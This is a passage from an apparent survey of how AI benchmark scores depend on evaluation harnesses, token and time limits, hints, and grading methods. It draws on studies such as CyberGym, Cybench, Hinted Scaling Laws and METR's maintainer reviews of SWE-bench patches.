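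Planning may also have mattered more in Starace's experiment than it would in normal use, because all five models ran with their reasoning mode switched off. A model that reasons at length before it acts can make a plan without a separate planning role. Liu and Han switched off a Qwen model's reasoning in their three harnesses. Its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose by two to three points in Claude Code and OpenCode. With only 45 tasks, this is weak evidence that a fuller harness can replace some of the model's own reasoning.

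### Long records, unreadable answers and retries

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5.5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent has to break into over many steps. The model did better when the harness used compaction to keep the relevant facts as the record grew. OpenAI concludes that testing without compaction underestimates what some models can do.

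Compaction matters less when the record of a run nearly fits in the context window. Mini-SWE-agent has no compaction, so a run ends when the window is full. With Qwen3.8-27B, this happened in 11 of 45 runs in one round on the hard tasks, and in at most one run in each of the other harnesses. Yet the model solved 17 tasks in that round, against 19 of 43 in Claude Code and 17 in OpenCode. Most of the runs that filled the window were on tasks that the model also failed in the other two harnesses. The window in these runs held 131,000 tokens. Liu and Han cite an experiment with a 20,000-token window, in which better context management nearly doubled a small model's score.

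Parsing errors can look like failures of ability. METR read the transcripts of tasks on which the product harnesses had done unusually badly and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. It rescored those runs. In an experiment with small open models in *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026), the parser found a label in only 88% of replies on one benchmark when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

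Li and colleagues also ran one Qwen model through three popular evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and by up to 22.7 points on BBQ, a test of social bias. One package compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer, while another compared only the probabilities of the letters A to D. Each package also drew its own sample of 300 questions, so the spread has more than one cause.

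Retries determine whether a small failure ends a run. Claude Code and OpenCode both limit the length of a single response. When Qwen3.8-27B hit the limit in Claude Code, the harness prompted it to continue. OpenCode didn't, and 34 of its runs on the 445 tasks ended with a response cut off; 33 of those failed. A further test suggests that these cut-offs explain only part of OpenCode's deficit of eight to nine points. Liu and Han took 73 tasks on which responses had been cut off and ran each twice with the old limit and twice with a higher one. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is six or seven more tasks per round, or about 1.5 points on the whole set. Prompting the model to continue might recover more runs than raising the limit does.

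In Starace's experiment, the more structured harnesses recovered from errors more often. Among Level 2 runs in which a tool call failed, 38% ended with a correct answer in ReAct, 57% in the planner-actor-rater harness, and 51% in the planner-then-executor harness. The planner-actor-rater harness could have done better than ReAct because its rater sends back bad answers, but ReAct also had different tools, which could explain why both other harnesses did better.

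A harness can do so much of the error handling that the score no longer depends on the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues built ComtradeBench, in which an agent has to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Its original harness retries failed requests, fetches every page, removes duplicates and submits the result. On one task with five seeds, seven models using this harness submitted identical, correct files. When the models had to do these jobs themselves, four still scored 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and two scored zero.

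### Limits on tokens, steps and time

A token limit lowers a score only if it stops runs that would have succeeded. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute by giving six models 5 million to 30 million tokens per run on five benchmarks. They added earlier data from two cybersecurity benchmarks with even larger budgets. Published evaluations often allow far fewer tokens, such as 64,000 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The harness used compaction, and the model could submit up to 999 answers in one run.

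Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets on FrontierMath, TerminalBench, Humanity's Last Exam and the cybersecurity tasks, but less so on other benchmarks. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. A fixed small budget can therefore understate newer models' capabilities more than older ones', and make progress look slower than it is. OpenAI cites another Institute result, in which raising the budget on a cyber range from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

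Some of this gain comes from submitting repeatedly rather than working longer on a single answer. In one condition, the harness reported whether each submission was correct and ended the run at the first success, so the model could make many checked guesses. In the other, the harness confirmed only that the answer was saved. Repeated submission helped on every benchmark, and the feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. A score with feedback is a reasonable estimate for jobs where the user can check the result, such as breaking into a system, but it would be too high for a medical question that nobody can check on the spot.

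When METR raised the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, the estimated time horizon barely changed. More tokens can't help an agent that stops early, and METR suspects that prompting the agents not to give up would have improved their results somewhat. METR's tasks also differ from the Institute's, and its agents didn't get hundreds of chances to submit.

Limits on steps or time can favour one harness even when the evaluator sets them equally. Vats and Golev capped every run at 15 minutes and capped Goose and OpenHands-SDK at 40 turns, but OpenCode had no setting for a turn limit. Depending on the model, 12% to 29% of OpenCode's runs with a recorded turn count reached at least 40 turns. With MiniMax, Goose solved four fewer tasks than OpenCode, and eight of Goose's 50 runs failed at the turn limit. The missing cap could therefore account for this gap, the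 largest in the study, although OpenHands-SDK matched OpenCode's score despite being capped.

Liu and Han tested the effect of a time limit. OpenCode had a shorter limit than Claude Code on the hard tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, and 12 of its runs timed out over two rounds. When they repeated both rounds with the longer limit, no run timed out, but successes rose only from 31 to 32 out of 89. Most of the runs that had timed out would apparently have failed anyway.

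### Choosing the most favourable harness

When results depend on the harness, an evaluator can influence a ranking by choosing which harness to report. Li and colleagues measured how much this choice can change rankings, testing three open models of similar size (Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B) on five benchmarks related to safety and bias. They varied the prompt template, the token sampling method, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method, choosing only from options that evaluators already use.

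For the four benchmarks where the models could answer in free text, Li and colleagues divided the variance in scores between the models and the implementation choices. The implementation choices explained at least as much variance as the model's identity on every benchmark except TruthfulQA. Interactions, which were counted separately, explained 41 to 54%. The three models were similar in size, which left little variance for the model to explain, so the result doesn't mean that the prompt matters more than the model in general.

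The choice of setup could also change which of two models was ahead. In the most unstable pair on TruthfulQA, one model was ahead in 23 of the 48 setups, an almost even split. On XSTest, which measures needless refusals, an evaluator could produce all six possible rankings of the three models by changing the setup. Five were still possible with only the more conventional prompts and settings.

Part of the instability comes from mixing two scoring methods that measure different things. When Li and colleagues scored TruthfulQA only by comparing answer probabilities, the ranking was the same in all 12 setups. With free-text answers alone, the most unstable pair of models still switched order in about a third of the setups. Li and colleagues also counted every lead, however small, and each score is based on about 295 questions, so some of the reversals must be due to chance.

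Starace's results show that an evaluator could also change the ranking of much stronger models by choosing their harnesses. On Level 2 of GAIA, GPT-5.5 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by seven points in ReAct, and Gemini led by four in the planner-then-executor harness. An evaluator who ran Gemini in its best harness and GPT-5.5 in its worst could report a ten-point lead for Gemini, and both scores would be accurate.

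Trying many harnesses raises the best score even if they are all equally good. If an evaluator runs ten of them once each, and the standard deviation between reruns is 1.5 points, the highest score will on average be about 2.3 points above the true level. Tuning a harness on the test questions can inflate the score further. In Evo-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the harness while it could see results on 160 validation tasks, and its best score on those tasks was at least 51.4. The final harness scored 45.8 on 448 new tasks chosen to be equally difficult. Overfitting, chance, and late changes that made the harness worse all contributed to the drop.

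## Experiments that change how much help the model gets

Unlike a change of harness, a hint changes the task itself by making it easier. Evaluators add hints to find out where a model gets stuck, to distinguish between models that would otherwise all score zero, or to imitate users who already know something about their problem. A hint can reveal where to look, which method to use, the intermediate goals, or part of the solution.

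### What a hint reveals

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 security flaws that developers had already repaired in real software. The agent has to write an input that crashes the old version of a program but not the repaired one. In some conditions it also receives the record of such a crash, which narrows the search by listing the functions, files and line numbers involved.

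Other hints name a method. In *The Agent's First Day*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to choose advertising channels within a budget. One of their hints was to treat the task as a knapsack problem, a standard exercise in fitting the most value into a limited space, which textbook algorithms solve exactly.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) divides each of 40 capture-the-flag challenges into a list of intermediate goals. In these challenges, a competitor breaks into a computer system to retrieve a secret string called the flag. One challenge is a website that uses one-time passwords. The agent has to answer five questions: which file contains the login details, which file contains the flaw in the password check, which operator in google2fa.php is at fault, what type of value gets past the check, and what the flag is. These questions reveal more than the goals, because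 the third contains the answer to the second. In one run, GPT-4o got the second question wrong, then answered the rest correctly and retrieved the flag.

*Before They Can Solve* (2026) gives the model part of the solution. It tests base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't yet been trained as assistants. On coding tasks that need a series of tool calls, these models typically fail every one of a very large number of tries. The evaluator therefore starts them partway through a stronger model's successful run, just before its decisive step, and checks whether any of several continuations solves the task.

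CyberGym combines its hints into four levels, each of which adds to the one before:

| Level | What the agent receives | Situation it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The faulty code | Searching for unknown flaws |
| 1 | Also a short description of the flaw | Working from a public report |
| 2 | Also the record of a crash | Working from a report that locates the fault |
| 3 | Also the repair and the repaired code | Attacking users who haven't installed an update |

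In 2025, an agent running GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the flaws at level 0, about 9.4% at level 1, and many more at levels 2 and 3. These scores shouldn't be combined in one table, because the task differs by level. At level 0, the agent may look for any flaw, but it gets no credit for one that the repair didn't fix, since its input then crashes both the original and repaired versions. Mixing levels could also reverse a ranking. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 7.8% at level 1, below GPT-4.1, but it would appear about four points ahead in a table that used GPT-4.1's level 0 score.

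Hints help some models more than others, so an evaluator can't correct for a hint by subtracting a standard amount from every model's score. Cybench reports three measures: the share of challenges solved without the subtask questions, the share solved with them, and the average share of subtasks answered correctly. The table gives the results for four of the eight models tested.

| Model | Solved without subtasks | Solved with subtasks | Subtasks answered |
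|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

A different model leads each column, but each model attempted each of the 40 challenges only once. With subtasks, Claude solved one fewer challenge and GPT-4o solved two more, and these differences could easily be chance. The step limit also changed, from 15 steps for a whole challenge without subtasks to five per subtask with them, so an agent could take up to 25 steps on a challenge with five subtasks.

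The subtasks had a clearer effect on which challenges the models could solve at all. Without subtasks, no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Given subtasks, three attempts and a better terminal, Claude solved one that had taken the fastest team just over two hours.

### Trading hints for scale

If hints raised scores in a regular way, an evaluator could use scores with hints to estimate what models can do without them. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, applied this idea to forecasting. Before an expensive training run, developers train smaller models and extrapolate their results with a formula called a scaling law. They measure a model's scale by its number of parameters or by the number of arithmetic operations used in training (FLOPs). On a hard benchmark, the small models all score close to zero, so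 there is no trend to extrapolate.

Van Adrichem and colleagues made the benchmarks easier by an adjustable amount, H, with H = 0 as the original test. They used three methods:

- Truncation puts the first part of a correct solution into the prompt. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30%.
- Masking shows the whole solution with randomly chosen words blanked out. At H = 0.3, 30% of the words are visible.
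- Logit mixing needs a stronger model as a teacher. The software adds H times the teacher's logits, the raw scores behind its next-token probabilities, to the evaluated model's own, so the teacher has more influence as H rises.

The main test used Delphi, a set of open models trained the same way with 12 amounts of computation, from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. They answered 256 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Four families of finished assistant models, three Qwen and one Gemma, answered AIME problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

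For every model, average accuracy rose smoothly with H. More help acted much like a larger model, and a single formula fitted both:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of the model's scale, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A and L are the upper and lower ends of the curve, and F is a floor for models too weak to have reached its rising part. The ratio β₂/β₁ is the number of tenfold increases in scale that one unit of help, H, replaces.

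For a worked example with invented coefficients, let A = 1, L = F = 0, β₁ = 1.5, β₂ = 6 and β₃ = −35.5. The formula then gives these accuracies:

| Training FLOPs | H = 0 | H = 0.25 | H = 0.5 | H = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.4% | 1.8% | 7.6% | 26.9% |
| 10²¹ | 1.8% | 7.6% | 26.9% | 62.2% |
| 10²² | 7.6% | 26.9% | 62.2% | 88.1% |
| 10²³ | 26.9% | 62.2% | 88.1% | 97.1% |

The exchange rate is 6/1.5 = 4, so increasing H by 0.25 raises the score as much as using ten times the computation. The smallest model with H = 0.75 scores the same as a model with a thousand times its computation and no hint.

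Suppose a developer has trained only the two smallest models and wants to predict the largest model's score on the original test. The small models' unhinted scores, 0.4% and 1.8%, are about one and five correct answers out of 256, too few to fit a curve. At H = 0.5, they score 7.6% and 26.9%. The inputs to σ that give these scores are −2.5 and −1, so a tenfold increase in computation adds 1.5, which is β₁. Comparing one model's scores at different hint levels gives β₂ in the same way, and β₃ follows. The developer then sets H to 0 and C to 23 and predicts a score of 26.9% for the largest model without training it.

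With real models, hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. The best Delphi forecast used logit mixing with models of at most 10²⁰ FLOPs and came within three points of the 10²³-FLOP model's true score of 25.9%. The forecast from a standard scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and including models up to 10²² FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points.

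The large median error of the standard law comes partly from cases in which the unhinted scores barely constrain it. Using the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted that a larger one would score nearly 100% on AIME. That model scored 12%, and the forecast with hints was three points off. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose their main comparisons from families in which some models score near zero and others don't, which is where hints should help most. The hinted forecast was closer in 17 of these 19 comparisons. Only Delphi was built for this kind of forecasting, so the method's accuracy on other training recipes is less certain. Its accuracy also depends on averaging out random variation between training runs. The average error with logit mixing rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 when the forecast used one Delphi model at each amount of computation instead of three.

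### Ranking models that score near zero

Hints can also separate models whose scores are too close to distinguish on the original test. In the invented table, the two smallest models differ by 1.4 points without a hint and by 35 points at H = 0.75. Scores are noisier near 50% accuracy, but the gap grows much faster than the noise, from 0.7 standard errors to 4.2 on a 60-question test taken once.

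Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on two sets of seven weak models. Without hints, the models scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME and between 1.7% and 3.0% on HLE. To establish the true order, the researchers ran each model 4,096 times on every AIME problem and 1,024 times on every HLE question. They then used Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, to measure how well a few runs recovered that order.

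Using one truncated hint per problem, with the hint level varying across problems, raised τ by 0.33 on AIME and 0.27 on HLE compared with one unhinted run per problem. Without hints, reaching the same τ took about five runs per problem on AIME and six on HLE. The ranking from hinted runs is still rough, since τ at a typical hint level was 0.48 on both benchmarks, which means about a quarter of the pairs were in the wrong order.

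More runs don't remove this error if the hint itself changes the models' ranking. With masking, the model families gained at different rates on AIME and their curves crossed, so a hinted run was no better than an unhinted one. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore give the hinted score less weight as the number of unhinted runs grows.

For models this weak, the ranking depends on the measure even without hints. On HLE, ranking models by average accuracy and ranking them by whether they succeed at least once in 50 tries gave nearly unrelated orders (τ = 0.05). Hints can't recover a single order of ability if the measures taken without hints give different orders.

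### When more of the solution doesn't help

The smooth curves are averages over many problems, and the curve for a single problem can look very different. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a small Qwen model on problems from three mathematics contests, giving it more and more of the reasoning that a related model had written for the same problem. They split the reasoning into episodes at phrases such as "let me verify" and added one episode at a time.

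The model solved 36% to 50% of the problems without a hint, depending on the contest, and another 23% to 33% with only a few episodes of reasoning. But on 68% to 75% of the problems, it succeeded with some number of episodes and then failed when given more. Fan and colleagues conclude that a few pivotal episodes matter more than length and that additional ones can distract the model.

These reversals are compatible with a smooth average, as an invented set of four problems shows:

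| Share of the reasoning shown | None | 25% | 50% | 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | fails | solved | fails | solved | solved |
| Problem 2 | fails | fails | solved | fails | solved |
| Problem 3 | fails | fails | solved | solved | fails |
| Problem 4 | fails | fails | fails | solved | solved |
| Problems solved | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Three of the four problems have a reversal, but the total never falls, because the reversals occur at different points and partly cancel out, and because each longer portion includes the decisive step for more of the problems. Only the total has to follow a regular pattern to forecast results for a whole benchmark.

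The hints also differed. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten correct solutions per AIME or HLE problem, written by frontier models and edited to stop before the answer. Using ten averages out the quirks of any one solution. Fan and colleagues used one model's working notes, including passages that reconsidered earlier steps. A longer portion of such notes may add another mistake instead of more of the solution.

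Some of the reversals may also be sampling noise. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of solving a problem at each of 25 hint lengths and tries each length once. It would have only a 28% chance of succeeding at all 25, so most such problems would show a reversal even though the extra text did no harm. Determining whether a particular episode misled the model would take many runs with and without it.

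### Hints given one at a time

Studies of single tasks can show which kind of help a model was missing. In an advertising task from Fu and colleagues, GPT-4o had to read the density of potential customers off a map, then choose the channels that would reach the most people for the money. Its score was the share of checkpoints it passed. A human expert supplied two hints, first separately and then together. One gave the correct density figures, and the other named the knapsack problem.

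| | Method not named | Method named |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own figures | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Correct figures | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The agent scored 0.31 with no hints, 0.62 when given the right figures, and 0.85 when instead told which method to use. The study also tested both hints together, so unlike the Memphis study, it can separate their effects. Naming the method raised the score by 0.54 on its own and by 0.38 when the agent already had the right figures. With both hints, the agent reached the maximum score of 1.00, so the figures and the method had both been problems, and no others remained.

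These scores also depend on the grader. When the hint only named the method, the agent scored 0.85 even though it used wrong figures and so produced a wrong final plan. All-or-nothing grading would have made that hint appear useless.

In a second task, planning a team event, GPT-4o scored 0.17 without help because it chose a date when people weren't free. Giving it the valid dates and the necessary data files raised the score to 0.72. Neither advice on how to use the data nor a complete strategy for finding the best plan raised it further, because the agent kept making mistakes in the final calculations. Fu and colleagues give one score per condition, so small differences would mean little, but these jumps are large.

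A fixed series of hints can give a strong model more than it needs. Le, Yadavally and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback*, adjust the hints to the model instead. Their benchmark has 440 faulty programs submitted to a programming contest site. The model first tries to repair a program without help. If some of the hidden tests still fail, it gets a hint about one group of related failures, at one of six levels:

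| Level | What the hint reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The symptom | The result is too large |
| 2 | The kind of input that causes it | It happens when values repeat |
| 3 | What the program fails to keep track of | It loses information about repeated values |
| 4 | The suspicious part of the code | The fault is in the loop that updates the count |
| 5 | The missing idea | One occurrence has to be treated differently from several |
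| 6 | A direction for the repair | Add repeated values together instead of overwriting them |

If a repair fails, the next hint is one level more direct, and if it succeeds, hints on the next group of failures start one level lower. A separate model, GPT-OSS 120B, writes the hints, and the software rejects any that reveal something reserved for a higher level. A repair earns six points if a level 1 hint was enough and one point if it took a level 6 hint, so a higher average over all groups of failures means the model needed less help. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 4.79 points and Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.76.

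Hints narrowed the gaps between these models. Without help, DeepSeek repaired 66% of the programs and Gemma 10%. After up to ten rounds of hints, DeepSeek repaired 99% and Gemma 72%. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, hints widened the gaps between models because they raised scores from near zero, whereas here DeepSeek had almost no room left to improve.

Some of these gains came from trying again, as a control without hints showed. Le and colleagues let two models revise their programs for the same number of rounds but gave them no hints:

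| Model | First attempt | More attempts, no hints | More attempts with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 53% | 79% | 95% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 36% | 58% | 91% |

Of Gemini's 42-point gain, 25 points came from the extra attempts and 17 from the hints. For Qwen, the hints contributed more, 33 of 55 points. Comparing only the first and last columns would make the hints seem responsible for each model's whole gain.

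### Measuring help in bits

Hint levels are not comparable across benchmarks. Level 2 means a crash record in CyberGym but a kind of input in the code-repair scale, and H = 0.5 may be a lot of help on one problem and none on another. In the 2024 milestone method, evaluators divide a task into stages and help the agent by setting it up at the start of each one. They then multiply the stages' success rates to estimate the agent's chance of completing the whole task alone.

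*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) reanalyses an early use of this method by Phuong and colleagues. Two Gemini models each failed all ten runs at each of the four stages of a task called "Implement paper". The estimated upper limit on their chance of completing the task was below one in 2,700. The same kind of calculation would have given a limit of about 9% from forty failed attempts at the whole task. The extra precision depends on the assumption that an agent starting from a prepared position does as well as one that got there by itself. Højmark and colleagues reported in the same year that estimates from milestones can be too low. One possible reason is that an agent can reach the goal by a route that skips a stage.

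A newer method measures help in bits, the unit of information. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, tested whether models could come up with the main idea of a research paper they hadn't seen. The tested model asks multiple-choice questions and states in advance how likely it thinks each answer is. A second model, the guide, knows the paper and can only choose among the answers. If the tested model gave the chosen answer a probability p, the help counts as −log₂ p bits. An answer it considered 50% likely counts as one bit, and one it considered 30% likely counts as 1.74. The run ends when a judge accepts the tested model's idea as equivalent to the paper's.

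K is the total help in a guided run, measured in bits. If the tested model chose its own answers at random with the stated probabilities, it would follow the same path with probability 2⁻ᴷ, leaving aside its other random choices. Wen and colleagues prove that the model's chance of reaching an acceptable idea without help is at least the average of 2⁻ᴷ over guided runs. The chance can be much higher because other paths may also succeed.

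Across 87 papers, the models were nearly tied. Fable 5.1 needed a median of 69.9 bits, Opus 5 needed 70.4 and GPT-6 Astra needed 71.6. They differed more on difficult papers. To cover 80% of the papers, Fable needed 104 bits, Astra 111 and Opus 141. In development tests on 40 other papers with a more lenient judge, two runs of Opus had medians of 45.0 and 46.4 bits, although the number of bits needed for individual papers varied considerably between the runs. Using a different guide model changed the median by only 0.1 bits.

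A measurement in bits still describes the whole system rather than the model alone. More reasoning effort raised Opus's median from 45.0 to 54.6 bits, and a different way of shortening the record lowered Astra's from 74.9 to 68.1 under the stricter judge. The method also works only for help that the model can turn into a question with stated probabilities. It can't measure a page of advice in bits, and the page's length is a poor substitute. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a single example with a yes-or-no label can supply many bits if it shows a model which of its existing abilities to use.

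### Hidden ability or a measure of the hint

A high score with a hint may mean that the model already had the ability and lacked one fact, or the score may mostly measure what the hint contained.

Measuring hints in bits gives one way to test the first reading. Suppose a model considers eight methods equally likely and always succeeds once told the right one. That hint is worth three bits, so by the theorem the model should succeed without it at least one time in eight. If it fails a hundred times in a row, the right method was not one of eight equally likely candidates, and the hint supplied more than a choice among methods the model already had in mind.

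Van Adrichem and colleagues built a pure case of the second reading as a control. With probability H, their software gave the correct answer in the model's place, and otherwise the model answered. A model with an unhinted accuracy of a then scores H + (1 − H)a. At H = 0.5, every model that scored zero before now scores 50%, so the floor effect seems to be gone, but those models are still tied. They prove that hints of this kind can't improve any forecast, because the new scores depend only on the old ones. To be useful for forecasting, a hint has to raise scores by different amounts, according to abilities that the unhinted test couldn't detect.

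Truncated hints passed this test, since they recovered much of the true order among models with nearly equal unhinted scores. A model also needs some ability to use the hints. Delphi models below 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12% under truncation, even when the prompt contained the whole solution except the answer. Their low hinted scores rule out a single missing fact as the only obstacle.

Logit mixing comes closer to measuring the hint. As the hint level H grows, every model's accuracy approaches the teacher's, and at moderate to high levels the teacher alone would score higher than the mixture. The same H can also give different models different amounts of help. Smaller Qwen2.5 models beat larger ones at intermediate levels because they favored their own first choices less strongly, so the teacher's choice replaced theirs more often. At H = 1, when the teacher and the evaluated model had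 different first choices, the teacher's choice ranked first after mixing 51% of the time with the smallest model and 37% with a larger one. Rescaling the teacher's logits largely restored the expected order, with larger models scoring higher.

A leaked answer has the same effect as the control. Van Adrichem and colleagues searched their edited solutions for the final answer and found a matching number or phrase in 19 of 600 for AIME and 158 of 1,760 for HLE. Only four of the AIME matches and two of the HLE matches gave the answer away, and the rest were coincidences. They masked GSM8K less strictly, removing the line with the final answer but not its other appearances. The last step of a GSM8K solution normally calculates the answer, so a model could sometimes copy it, and masked scores on GSM8K may somewhat overstate reasoning ability.

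Even a hint that leaks nothing can favour one model if someone wrote it around that model's mistakes, as Ahmed and Khalil did with Sol's. Fu and colleagues chose their hints to isolate where GPT-4o failed, so a model that reads the map correctly but miscalculates costs would gain little from the density figures, and its smaller gain would not mean that it had less hidden ability.

Taking hints from a third party reduces this risk. The frontier models that wrote the AIME and HLE solutions were not among the models tested. The code-repair benchmark goes further by basing each hint on the tested model's own current errors. This makes models harder to compare, because they rarely see the same hints and their final repair rates come from different amounts of help. Comparing the hint level at which each repair succeeded is fairer but imperfect, because levels carry over from one group of failures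 to the next. A model that has just failed may therefore get a more direct hint than it needs and earn fewer points for the repair.

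## Studies that grade the same work in different ways

Regrading saved outputs leaves the agent's work unchanged, so any change in the score comes from the grader. A grader can reject correct work (a false failure) or accept faulty work (a false pass). All the common kinds of grader make both errors, for different reasons.

| Grader | Typical false failure | Typical false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A right answer in another form, such as 0.5 for 1/2 | A lucky guess |
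| Answer extraction | A right answer that the program can't find in the reply | A letter mentioned in passing that happens to be right |
| Test suite | Working code that lacks a detail the tests require | A bug in a part of the code that no test covers |
| Rubric (a list of criteria with points) | Good work that omits a listed feature | Bad work in the right form |
| Model grader | Sound work that the model misunderstands | A fluent answer whose error it misses |
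| Human review | Acceptable work that a strict reviewer dislikes | A fault that a quick reading misses |

### How grading errors change the gap between models

Let q be the share of a model's work that is correct, f the share of correct work that the grader fails, and g the share of faulty work that it passes. The measured score is then

q(1 − f) + (1 − q)g

In the invented example below, the grader fails 10% of correct work. It passes 20% of each model's faulty work in the middle column, and 40% of Model B's in the last column.

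| | Work that is correct | Score, same error rates | Score, more of B's faulty work passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 62% | 62% |
| Model B | 50% | 55% | 65% |
| A's lead | 10 points | 7 points | −3 points |

Model A loses six points to false failures and gains eight from false passes. Its score of 62% is therefore only two points too high, although the grader was wrong about 14% of its work. When the error rates are the same for both models, the measured lead is the true lead multiplied by 1 − f − g, here 0.7. As long as f and g add up to less than one, the order can reverse only if the error rates differ between the models.

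With these error rates, a model that gets 95% of its work right scores 86.5%, and a model that gets 5% right scores 23.5%. False failures therefore lower scores most for models near the top of a benchmark, and false passes raise scores most for models near the bottom.

### Finding the answer in a reply

Exact match works only if the answer arrives in the expected form, so many evaluators first extract it from the reply with a short program. Differences in these programs can lead two laboratories to report different scores for the same model. The American, British and Singaporean AI institutes got different results when they ran the same model on GSM8K with the same style of prompt. They traced the discrepancy to parsing and token limits, according to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about the experiments that became Gringras (2026), *Safety Under Scaffolding*.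 In Gringras's experiments, a bug in the extraction program produced a false gap of 48 points on one benchmark. The scores looked normal, and only a comparison of individual replies with their grades revealed the bug.

A reply usually counts as wrong if the grading program can't extract an answer from it. But on one of Gringras's benchmarks, which measures sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), five such replies counted as safe, presumably because the model hadn't chosen the flattering option.

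Keyword searches are also unreliable for judging whether a model refused a request. Gringras compared a keyword method with a model grader and found that relying on keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. According to the post, the keyword method mistook long, explanatory refusals for partial compliance.

### Code that passes its tests but that maintainers would reject

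The maintainers who run a software project care whether other people can read and extend a patch (a proposed change to the code), which a test suite doesn't check. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, one per task, and judged none ready to merge.

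Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, which is too few for a precise estimate. Even if half of all passing patches were good enough, a sample of four would contain no good ones one time in 16. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, which METR counted as a defect, but only one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that the four would take an average of 26 minutes to repair, compared with the 1.3 hours that the original developers took for a whole task.

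METR (2026) repeated the comparison with better controls. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. This time METR asked them to ignore missing tests. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which suggests that a rejection partly reflects the reviewer's taste, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for this.

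The maintainers' scores averaged 35 points below the test suite's before that adjustment and 24 points below after it. These figures imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is considerable because it is based on only 47 patches. If the true figure were anywhere from 55% to 81%, the adjusted gap would be between 16 and 30 points, which is still large.

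How many of these rejections are grading errors depends on what the score is meant to measure. A patch that fixes the bug in an ugly way is a false pass if the score is meant to measure work a project could use, but not if it is meant to measure bugs fixed. Some rejected patches didn't resolve the issue or broke other code, and those are false passes in both cases. The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5 had 61 patches that passed the tests and Claude Opus 4 had 60, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, which is the kind of difference that can reverse a ranking.

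It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When only the models that were the best at their release were counted, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The models had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would revise the patch after the maintainer's comments, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

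### Correct code that fails its tests

A test suite can also be too strict. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test file imports a function, `get_annotation`, whose name is not in the task description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that was not in the description. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three faults.

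The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI selected because a strong model kept failing them, and it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. That is still more than Epoch AI's estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks are flawed. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on the fact that the benchmark includes only issues whose fixes the maintainers had merged. But even when a merged fix is good, the tests may reject other correct solutions.

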